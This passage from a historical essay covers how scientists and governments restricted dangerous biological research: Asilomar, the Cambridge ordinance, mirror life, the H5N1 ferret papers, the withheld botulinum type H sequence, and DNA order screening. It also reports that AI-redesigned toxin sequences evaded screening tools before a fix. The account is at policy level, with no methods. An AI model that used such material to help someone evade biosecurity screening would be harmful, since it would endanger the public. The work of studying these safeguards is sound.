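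Time compared the appeal to the physicists' campaign of 1939, but Berg's committee asked for less than Szilard had. It wanted rivals to postpone experiments, while Szilard had wanted them to withhold finished results. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped develop the technique and were restricting their own work too. The committee also had the National Academy's endorsement, as Breit had in 1940.

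### Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited researchers who were using recombinant DNA or considering it, experts on its possible hazards, and people the session chairmen picked. They did not seek official representatives of government agencies.

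Dworkin (1978), one of four lawyers who took part, gives a sceptical eyewitness account in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. Apart from a short talk on the first afternoon, the meeting left public policy until the third night, when three of the lawyers had twenty minutes each. People who raised policy earlier got no answer or were told they were out of order. Speakers repeatedly said it was crucial to avoid outside control, but nobody asked whether the research should be done at all. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), adds that the agenda excluded human genetic intervention and "possible abuses of the research".

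Dworkin warned the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. The warning alarmed them, though lawyers would have found it obvious. Several people drafting the conference statement told him that the legal session had strongly influenced their draft.

The statement's main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment that combined physical barriers with biological ones, such as host bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory.

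| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work likely to produce airborne droplets | DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes a dangerous product |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened hosts | Uncharacterised DNA from warm-blooded animals |
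| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Work that could seriously endanger staff or the public |

Berg and colleagues called for some experiments to wait, whatever the precautions, including work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or with toxin genes, and large cultures that could make a harmful product. They admitted that estimates of risk would be intuitive at first, and expected that many of the hazards might turn out less serious than they feared.

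Participants received the 2,500-word draft at 8.30 on the last morning and had to finish by noon. They proposed amendments so quickly that Dworkin struggled to write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the group was being "railroaded", but an overwhelming majority adopted the statement, and the organisers revised it afterwards. The organisers had promised that tapes of the meeting would serve only as an archive, so they asked the Academy to forbid copying them. This concealed little because reporters had attended the meeting.

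### From conference statement to federal guidelines

The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that drew largely on the Asilomar conference. A committee of mainly biomedical researchers had drafted them. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, and added requirements for weakened hosts. They applied to NIH-funded work, and Congress never extended them to private companies.

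The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. By then, Dworkin wrote, some of the promised benefits had begun to appear, but none of the threatened harms had. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the biotechnology industry around Boston, Scheffler (2025) also connects the loosening of federal rules with the Reagan administration's wider enthusiasm for deregulation. The scientific case for easing the rules was good, but the absence of accidents under the restrictions does not prove they were unnecessary.

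### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, a densely populated city next to Boston. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned renovations for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and some scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. On 8 June one of the mayor's secretaries noticed the *Boston Phoenix* cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard".

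The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He represented working-class residents of East Cambridge who lived beside factories and had little say over where the factories were built. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caused by years of work in the city. Vellucci asked whether it would be safer to do the experiments in a P4 laboratory far from any town. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the work was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the river where he used to fish.

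At Asilomar, biologists had asked how to manage risk inside laboratories, without suggesting that neighbours take part. Scheffler argues that Vellucci changed the question by treating the laboratory as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities already had broad powers. After two crowded hearings, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but *Current Opinion*, a report by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who opposed the laboratory, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments.

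The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would try to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, some had an interest in the research going ahead, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He instead appointed residents, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who served on a hospital board, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory designs and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT.

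According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and ran themselves like a jury, although none had experience of biological research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". It had a great advantage over the study group that considered the NSA's request to review cryptography papers a few years later, because the biologists' evidence was public and scientists on both sides could explain it. The study group had to take the evidence of danger on faith.

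In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council passed these rules on 7 February by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Institutions had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to monitor whether any survived in workers' bodies, and put a community representative on their safety committees. A new city committee could inspect laboratories. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment, with fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

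Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, both praised the board in *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report on the verdict for the student newspaper. Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria seemed strict enough for P4. Other biologists resented the ordinance. David Baltimore of MIT, an organiser of Asilomar, complained to his provost that it barred work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard took important gene-cloning experiments to a British government laboratory because he feared delays.

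Cambridge's rules helped attract companies. Gilbert's firm, Biogen, set up there in the early 1980s, partly because "the battle" had already "been fought". Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, but it faced two hundred worried residents, and the aldermen would not issue a permit. It eventually moved to Cambridge too. The firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. By 2024 some ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules of their own. Regulation did not destroy the research, as many scientists had feared it would.

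### Two readings of Asilomar

Historians and scientists still disagree about what happened at Asilomar. Luis Campos, the historian who led planning for its fiftieth-anniversary meeting, describes three common versions in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and some as an elitist exercise that shut others out.

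Despite his criticism, Dworkin supplies much of the case for the first version. The organisers stopped their own work, told the public why, and invited both reporters and opponents, at the risk of angering their colleagues. He thought few of them could have gained by speaking out. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) makes the related point that the scientists took on responsibility by declaring it in front of witnesses. Their influence reached well beyond the United States. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

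Berg later provided evidence for the critics. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes him as writing that the researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This fits Dworkin's memory of the warnings about outside control. Because molecular biologists knew the most about containment, they were bound to lead a discussion confined to it. Science for the People, which sent an open letter instead of attending, argued that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

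The scientists' wish to avoid legislation does not show that they were insincere about the danger, and they accepted stricter limits than the hazards turned out to require. Dworkin's more damaging criticism was that scientists who decide what controls apply to scientists can never refute the charge of self-interest, even if it is false. The Cambridge board could refute it because its members had no grants or careers at stake, although they came close to the experts' answer. The board also treated the wider "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond its remit, so adding outsiders did not by itself widen the agenda. Dworkin thought the conference had come too late for the basic question, because by 1975 the technique existed and scientists were already excited about it.

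Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar in February 2025, many of them early in their careers. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the 27 statements on governing biotechnology that participants drafted and endorsed. They also discussed mirror life, which nobody had yet made. Imperiale, who attended, had come to believe that researchers should not decide alone. He also doubted that a small meeting could control a technology that had become cheap and widespread.

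### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in research and promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria might fail to stop a whole mirror cell, because they evolved to deal with molecules of the ordinary handedness.

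Scientists had discussed this danger mostly in small private meetings until 12 December 2024, when 38 of them published a warning in *Science*. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and released a 299-page technical report on the risks. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their conclusion that mirror cells could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm", including lethal infections across many plant and animal species.

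A long analysis of why an organism would be so destructive is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it could interest someone who wants to do harm. But silence would have left well-meaning researchers working towards the same organism, as some of the authors once had. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm once they discussed the goal with people in other fields. Like McMillan and Abelson in 1940, specialists could miss a danger that depended on knowledge outside their own work. Publication was also less risky while nobody could build a mirror cell than it would have been later.

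The warning came early enough to answer Dworkin's complaint about Asilomar, but a warning this early is harder to test. Berg's committee could propose experiments to measure the hazards, whereas the decisive test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. The scientists who issued the warning say they cannot rule out a catastrophe, and a sceptic may fairly ask how much research a society should give up for a risk that rests on inference. The answer depends largely on which research that would be. Banning only the finished bacterium would block little research for now, but would let researchers develop every component. An earlier limit would be safer but could block useful work on drugs.

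Scientists have not agreed on that limit. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that participants at follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 agreed on the danger of a living mirror microbe but continued to debate earlier research. Scientists may also differ on what counts as work towards mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is still pursuing such bacteria. But the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards them, and names mirror genomes and full sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several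 of its basic parts.

The restraint still depends largely on voluntary commitments. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct for scientists and funders to prepare the way for government regulation of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible, whereas Berg's generation had hoped that self-restraint would keep legislators away. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) cites Asilomar's lack of public involvement as a mistake to avoid. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that researchers may now have a way to detect mirror life.

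## Biology papers and data held back: bird flu, botulinum toxin and protein design

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had postponed experiments nobody had yet done, two teams of influenza researchers in 2011 had already finished theirs and wanted to publish. The argument was therefore about how much of the results the journals should print.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a form of bird flu that rarely infects people. By 2011, about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died, but it did not spread easily between people. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had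 reached a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects.

Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, describes in *H5N1* (2014) how the papers came before the board. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice. The board consisted mostly of scientists from outside government. It had no legal power to stop publication or require changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, so the authors and the two journals still had the final say.

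On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including the board members' explanation of their reasons. They had agreed unanimously that the possible harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of the physicists in the 1940s.

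The board wanted to publicise the result, because health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but withhold the details that would let others reproduce it. The board assumed that some outsiders would get those details, since laboratories that monitor flu in birds and people might want to look for the same genetic changes in the wild. Google made a similar choice about its quantum circuits in 2026, but gave the details to nobody outside the company.

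On 20 January 2012 *Science* and *Nature* jointly published a letter from 39 influenza researchers declaring a 60-day moratorium on some of their research, according to The Scientist's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined the moratorium, which covered experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu spread more easily among mammals and any further work with the viruses that already spread among ferrets. Other work on H5N1 continued. American agencies that paid for or conducted the research covered by the moratorium also promised to observe it.

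### Geneva disagrees and the board reverses itself

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and heard from the two researchers. They concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, but only after someone had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety. They also extended the moratorium.

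Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that most of the participants at the meeting were flu researchers. They knew the subject well, but many belonged to the field whose freedom to publish was in question. The board's chairman, the geneticist Paul Keim, attended and was reportedly disappointed with the outcome. David Fidler, an international law expert, said the meeting had not broken the deadlock because Keim and the American officials still disagreed. He and others noted that it also had not weighed the overall risks and benefits of the research, which the WHO promised to address at later meetings with wider participation.

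Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. The members questioned both authors, heard unpublished data about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's account of the meeting, shows that the two sides disagreed about both what Fouchier's paper contained and how much risk to accept.

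| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses did spread through the air and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain |
| Would it help health officials? | It might improve monitoring and the choice of vaccines | Perhaps not soon, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and officials might watch for the wrong changes |

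The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information from them, and so would cooperate less on flu. The health secretary and the director of the NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after the board first asked for cuts.

The board had new information and different manuscripts when it reversed its first recommendation, so the reversal did not prove that recommendation wrong. But outsiders could not check how much the new evidence mattered, since some of it was secret. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that a leaked letter called the March meeting biased. Ehrlich writes that the secrecy led to false assumptions, inaccurate leaks and criticism from people who had not read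 the papers. The members had sworn to keep the discussions confidential, so they could not correct any of this, and the board lost credibility.

Ehrlich also thought the review came much too late. The experiments fell within categories that American advisers had years earlier listed as worrying, so the agency that funded them should have considered the danger at the start. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission with its own staff and budget and the power to set its own agenda. An agency that had paid for an experiment would have only a limited part in discussing it, because it would have an interest in seeing the results published.

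The researchers ended their moratorium on 23 January 2013. They had planned for it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* (2013) quotes their statement that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They supported resuming the experiments only in countries that had established rules for them. In October 2014 the White House imposed a pause of its own, suspending new grants for research that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous.

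### No way to deliver the details

*Science* and *Nature* had agreed in principle to cut details from the papers, but only if the American government found a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. The government said in December that it was working on a way to do this, but it had nothing ready by February.

Participants at the Geneva meeting considered what such a system would involve. Somebody would have to choose who qualified, judge their reasons, send them the material securely and prevent them from passing it on. The recipients would be in many countries with different laws. Participants could not say which organisation should run the system or who would be liable if something went wrong. They decided that nobody could set it up quickly enough, so cutting the papers was "not viable".

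They also doubted that the cuts would keep the details secret. Neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. He thought restricting them at that point would achieve little and that strict oversight of the laboratories was more urgent.

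These objections are strongest when the person to be kept out is an expert. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a few sophisticated adversaries from many unsophisticated ones. Sophisticated adversaries can probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it helps them little, but even an easy discovery may be an obstacle for unsophisticated ones. Cutting details that a flu specialist could work out might therefore still have stopped someone else, although that person would also have needed the skill and equipment to use them.

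Lewis and colleagues add that trying to impose secrecy late can backfire, because a public dispute shows adversaries which approaches experts consider most dangerous. Fouchier had announced his result three months before the board gave its advice, so the board could no longer keep the idea quiet. Newspapers around the world then covered the argument over whether to publish.

In March the board again asked the government to develop a secure way to share sensitive findings, and warned that results too dangerous to publish openly would probably emerge "in the very near future". Even the members who voted for publication thought such a system was urgently needed. It still did not exist when the next difficult case came the following year.

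### The Dutch export licence

The American debate about research in Rotterdam had surprised the Dutch government. Some officials wanted to block publication of Fouchier's paper, but no Dutch law gave them direct power to do it. They turned to European rules that require a licence to export goods and knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Officials saw the licence as the only tool available, according to Van der Bruggen (2015) in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation to diplomats and scientists in Geneva.

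The rules exempted basic research, and Fouchier said his work was basic. But he had also described it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which sounded more like applied research. According to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he at first intended to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied for the licence under protest.

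The Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, a letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary explains that he took into account the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it (Bleker, 2012). An advisory vote by 18 people in the United States was therefore a factor in a Dutch decision backed by criminal penalties.

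The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that similar studies would also need a licence under this ruling. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court annulled the judgment without deciding the principle. It held that the centre had no case because the centre had asked for a licence and received one. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the appeal ruling left the export control system intact.

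In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, a 2015 interview on the arms-control blog The Trench, van der Bruggen says most people thought the old rule still applied. A scientist who wanted to test it would have to go to court before accepting a licence. He also says the rule fitted its purpose poorly. Formally, an author might not need a licence to publish in a Dutch-owned journal in the Netherlands, even though readers abroad could see the article within minutes. Conference talks and emails raised the same problem. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public, but he had already presented his first results in Malta.

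Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and believed his experiment complied with it. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, did not find this strange. He thought a code could make scientists consider the danger but could not determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. The Dutch academy of sciences recommended a permanent committee that scientists could consult about such questions. The government declined, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent of the government.

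### A botulinum toxin with its sequence missing

In the bird flu case, government advisers asked scientists to withhold information they wanted to publish. A year and a half later, a scientist withheld information without a government request and refused to send federal laboratories the sample they wanted.

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had identified seven types, and the United States stocked antitoxin against all of them. In October 2013 a team under Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, which they called type H. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, and the antitoxin they tested did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but it let Arnon's team withhold this one until someone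 developed a treatment.

NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reconstructs the decision from interviews and emails it obtained under California's public records law. Arnon had met officials from the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI in May 2012. Robert Tauxe of the CDC understood that the officials had not recommended withholding the sequence. They did ask for the bacterium, to test whether existing medicines worked. California's health department told reporters that it had withheld the sequence because federal agencies had asked it to, but later admitted that this was untrue.

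The CDC first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. An NIH official wrote to Arnon in September 2012 that if the talks produced only letters, he would "simply declare defeat". Arnon also refused academic specialists. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked him repeatedly for the sequence, and says Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel wanted at least part of the sequence because laboratories elsewhere could not have recognised a patient poisoned by the new toxin without it. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, could not get the strain or the sequence either. He wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new.

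The journal's editors replied that they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected Arnon to share it. But they had not made sharing a condition of publication, so he could withhold the sequence with their permission and still refuse everyone who asked for it. An expert who reviewed the paper had agreed that immediate release was too risky, but advised the authors to wait a year or two, until a treatment existed, and then publish everything. Ending that embargo would have depended on someone getting the material needed to develop the treatment.

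Arnon's team kept the sequence off computer hard drives and deleted emails that might reveal it. Arnon worried that anyone could request it under the public records law, and he encouraged the editors to write in support of his decision in case of a legal challenge. Leonard Smith, an Army researcher and a friend of his, said Arnon did not want to be responsible for information that might harm the country. Smith had wanted the strain himself and regretted the delay, but he respected his friend's conviction.

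NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported in December 2014 that other laboratories had finally tested the toxin, and that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile protected mice and gave the same result in tests on nerve cells. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, A and F. The immune system recognises the part that resembled type A, so antibodies against type A stopped it.

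Arnon's team may have measured correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the team had used an older antitoxin from the Defense Department, which might have lost strength, while her own group had used the newer licensed product (*Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*). She stressed that this explanation was a guess. A second laboratory with the strain could have found the discrepancy early, but because of the secrecy, the alarming result went unchecked for years.

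Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. They knew by then that the CDC had neutralised the toxin, but Arnon's sequence was still unavailable, so they had to determine it again from the bacterium.

In a commentary, Keim, the former chairman of the biosecurity board, praised the Californian team for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that Arnon could have given them the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. He called it unethical to obstruct competitors for "personal, professional or commercial motives". To guard against this, he suggested that a third party with no stake in the research should hold such data, or that a restriction should have an end date.

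Lewis and colleagues similarly judge that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce, because fewer groups could work on a treatment. They also think the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon for terrorists rather than a global catastrophe, which strengthens the case for at least limited disclosure. The same reasoning would support more caution with a pathogen that could spread from person to person, as the bird flu viruses might have done.

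California's health department replied that it seldom discovered anything with implications for national security, and that it had chosen to proceed carefully because it saw no immediate threat. Its inexperience helps explain why the decision was hard for a state laboratory, and is also a good reason for having somebody more experienced make it. Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor and a member of the biosecurity board, told NPR that editors were handling such papers case by case without the necessary expertise. He and several other editors wanted a national board to advise them, but he did not know how legitimate researchers would get access to anything the board kept secret.

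### Companies that screen DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA had meanwhile set up more lasting controls on access. A laboratory can send one of these companies a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a policy paper from EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium. Someone could use the service to obtain part of a pathogen or the gene for a toxin without handling the natural organism.

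In November 2009 Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen every gene order. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put the five companies' combined market share at 80 per cent. The companies had consulted the FBI and others for over three years, according to the IGSC's announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

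Under the shared protocol, a company compares the ordered sequence with databases, including one of regulated pathogens, and checks that the customer is legitimate. It keeps records and may refuse an order or report it to the authorities. The American health department issued its own screening recommendations in 2010, within a year of the companies' protocol.

DNA synthesis companies that screen orders restrict access to physical DNA and do not try to keep sequences secret. The genomes of many dangerous organisms are in public databases, and a customer who orders part of one already has the sequence. The companies can turn away one customer and serve the next, whereas a journal that prints a sequence gives it to every reader. Screening therefore hinders legitimate research less than censorship would, because a scientist with a good reason to study a toxin can still buy the DNA.

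The arrangement also suits the companies. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes its purpose as the secure and responsible growth of the industry, and an attack using purchased DNA would be disastrous for every supplier. But the checks cost money, and a supplier outside the consortium can avoid the expense. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. Before joining, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but nobody tested it again. The IGSC still put its share of world capacity at about 80 per cent, so a customer refused by its members could try other suppliers.

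### AI-designed proteins and a third party to hold the data

Screening software checks orders for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered what would happen if someone used AI to redesign a known toxin. Protein-design programs can generate a protein with a similar shape but a rather different sequence, which the software might not recognise.

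Microsoft researchers and partners, including DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, reported in *Science* on 2 October 2025 that, in computer tests, screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. They had told the toolmakers about the weakness before making it public, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. After the fix, the tools caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work like the original proteins. The team used computer predictions to estimate which sequences would work and did not make the proteins.

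The researchers then faced the same choice as the flu scientists. Others needed the data to check the findings and improve screening, but the data also contained many redesigned toxins and showed which had escaped detection. The team published the main findings and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on safeguards for biological research.

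IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. Researchers who request it must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share the material. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. AI developers have since applied tiered access to entire models.

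*Science* accepted this in place of full publication, which gave the journal the kind of system for sharing withheld material that it and *Nature* had asked for in 2011. The arrangement also partly follows both of Keim's suggestions. IBBIS, which holds the material, did not do the research and does not compete with the applicants, and restrictions can end, though they have no fixed end date. Arnon could turn Rummel away by himself, but a committee decides on applications to IBBIS. Still, only the committee members can see both the material and the reasons for a refusal. Outsiders can judge the committee mainly by how many qualified applicants it admits and how quickly it replies.

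### Graded access to biological data

Proposals in 2026 would extend this approach from the data behind one paper to whole classes of biological data. Most data would stay open, but researchers would have to pass stricter checks to get the small part that could most help someone make a dangerous pathogen, for instance by training an AI model on it. The earlier cases are relevant to three objections to such a system.

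Graded access takes continuing work, because someone must vet applicants, store the data securely and investigate breaches for as long as the restriction lasts. This is manageable for one paper with a limited audience, but it would be much harder for a large database that laboratories around the world consult every day. Ehrlich expected a review commission to have a light workload because very little research is truly dangerous. Graded access could be manageable for the same reason, but only if the people who run it restrict very little, and officials who would be blamed for a disaster have a reason to restrict more.

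Critics also ask whether the checks would be fair. A reviewer can easily confirm that a professor at a famous university is genuine, but may struggle with a student, a small company or a scientist between jobs. Expert reviewers may also be the applicant's rivals. Johnson had 30 years of experience with botulinum toxin and still could not get the strain, so credentials are not enough if the person holding the material is not accountable for refusing.

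Access for foreign researchers may be the hardest question to settle. Arnon's remark about Iran suggests how fear of one government can end up excluding a laboratory in Germany. The countries that most need information about bird flu are often those where the virus circulates, and they also supply the samples that other countries study. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's members agreed that countries should share their flu viruses and get a share of the benefits in return. When the H5N1 dispute began later that year, the WHO warned that the research must not undermine this agreement. A system that gave access mainly to researchers from rich countries could also undermine it, because governments that could not see the results would have less reason to send samples.

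## Software flaws: from closed lists to public deadlines

In July 1851 Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition, told the lockmaker Chubb that he would try to open one of its locks the next day. Nobody from the firm came to watch. Hobbs opened the lock, which secured a strong-room in Westminster, in 25 minutes in front of eleven witnesses, then relocked it in seven. He then accepted a challenge from a rival firm, Bramah, which had long displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. He picked it in 51 hours, spread over sixteen days.

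Newspapers argued about whether anyone should discuss lock-picking in public. *On the Construction of Locks*, a treatise of 1853, reports that many well-meaning people thought the discussion would teach others to be dishonest, and calls this a fallacy. It argues that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, so only honest owners suffered from ignorance. It compares the case to a recent exposure of how London milkmen adulterated milk, which informed only their customers because the milkmen already knew how.

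*Fraser's Magazine* complained in November 1852 that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". It added that an encyclopaedia had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that fortunately few people knew. Hobbs's fame was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since it led people to a method already in print. Neither side had evidence of what burglars knew.

The publicity did improve locks. Chubb added parts that blocked the method Hobbs had used. After paying the reward, Bramah examined its padlock and found it inferior in three respects to the locks it was then selling. But better designs didn't protect people who already had the old locks on their doors. A software company can send a fix to every customer, so it has a reason for temporary secrecy that the lockmakers lacked. Keeping a flaw secret until the fix arrives protects everyone, provided nobody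 else finds it first. Since the late 1980s, software companies and the people who find flaws have mostly argued about how long that secrecy should last and who should decide.

### Zardoz, a list for trusted administrators

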